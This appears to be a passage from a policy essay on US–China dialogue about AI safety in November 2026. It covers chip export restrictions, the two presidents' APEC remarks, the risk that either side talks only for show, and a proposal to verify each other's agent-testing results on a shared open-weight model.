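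China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", as quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asked to settle the matter through consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. It did not specify the countermeasures, but Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* says they could include limits on rare earth exports. Neither ministry is known to have threatened the AI talks.

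In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but Washington imposed new chip restrictions anyway. One can defend them on security grounds, since fewer chips will probably slow the development of Chinese hacking models. However, the restrictions also make Chinese officials less likely to believe that Americans want to talk about safety for its own sake. Testing AI agents takes computing power too, and a developer short of chips may be tempted to test less.

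The two presidents' public remarks in Shenzhen on 19 November also seemed far apart. Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then ruled out "globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Xi asked Trump for closer communication and coordination between their countries, according to Xinhua, cited in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

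Trump's speech against global AI rules answers Carney better than it answers Xi, because a meeting of American and Chinese testers wouldn't regulate anyone and an arrangement between two countries isn't global. On the same day, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account also says Trump called for cooperation, though EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in it.

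Meanwhile, each government is gathering its own partners. On 15 November, the United States and nine other countries, including Japan and India, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. China has launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

At least some official contact continued despite that month's quarrel. Officers from both countries had discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the maritime talks in Shanghai opened two days after the chip rule came out, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two sides also agreed on topics for 2027. This is encouraging, although a chip rule is a milder provocation than Pelosi's visit.

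### If one side talks only for show

Kimmel suggests that either government might want to talk and do nothing because it needs another item for a summit's list of results, wants to look like a responsible power, or hopes to delay binding rules. The military understanding reported from Shenzhen may turn out to be an example of talk without action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that, by late November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

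Suppose the Americans explain their scoring rules while the Chinese delegates read out statements and file away their notes. The first premise would still be true, since an agent can stray across a border whatever the diplomats intend. But the Americans would learn almost nothing, so the second premise would fail for them. The third would fail inside Chinese companies, where the United States most needs it to hold. In the formula, a × b would be close to zero for the Americans while L and C remained, so the fourth premise would fail too. The same would happen to China if the Americans were the ones pretending.

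The outcome is a little better if the side that shares nothing still listens. If Chinese engineers quietly adopted an American test, their agents would be less likely to act in unintended ways, and Americans would benefit without learning anything in return. But American officials would find it hard to defend such a one-sided arrangement in Congress for long.

If both sides are only pretending to engage, little information leaks and the talks cost little. The danger is that the presidents will believe they have a working channel when nobody has staffed it. During an incident, they might lose hours waiting for a reply, which is worse than knowing from the start that they have to telephone each other.

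The Center advises having a way to "test, press and verify" whatever China agrees to. Specialists could start at their first meeting if each delegation brought the results of one test on the same open-weight model, along with the scoring rules. Either side could rerun the other's test at home within weeks. A delegation that came without results would show that it wasn't serious about verification, and the other side would have given up only its scoring rules.
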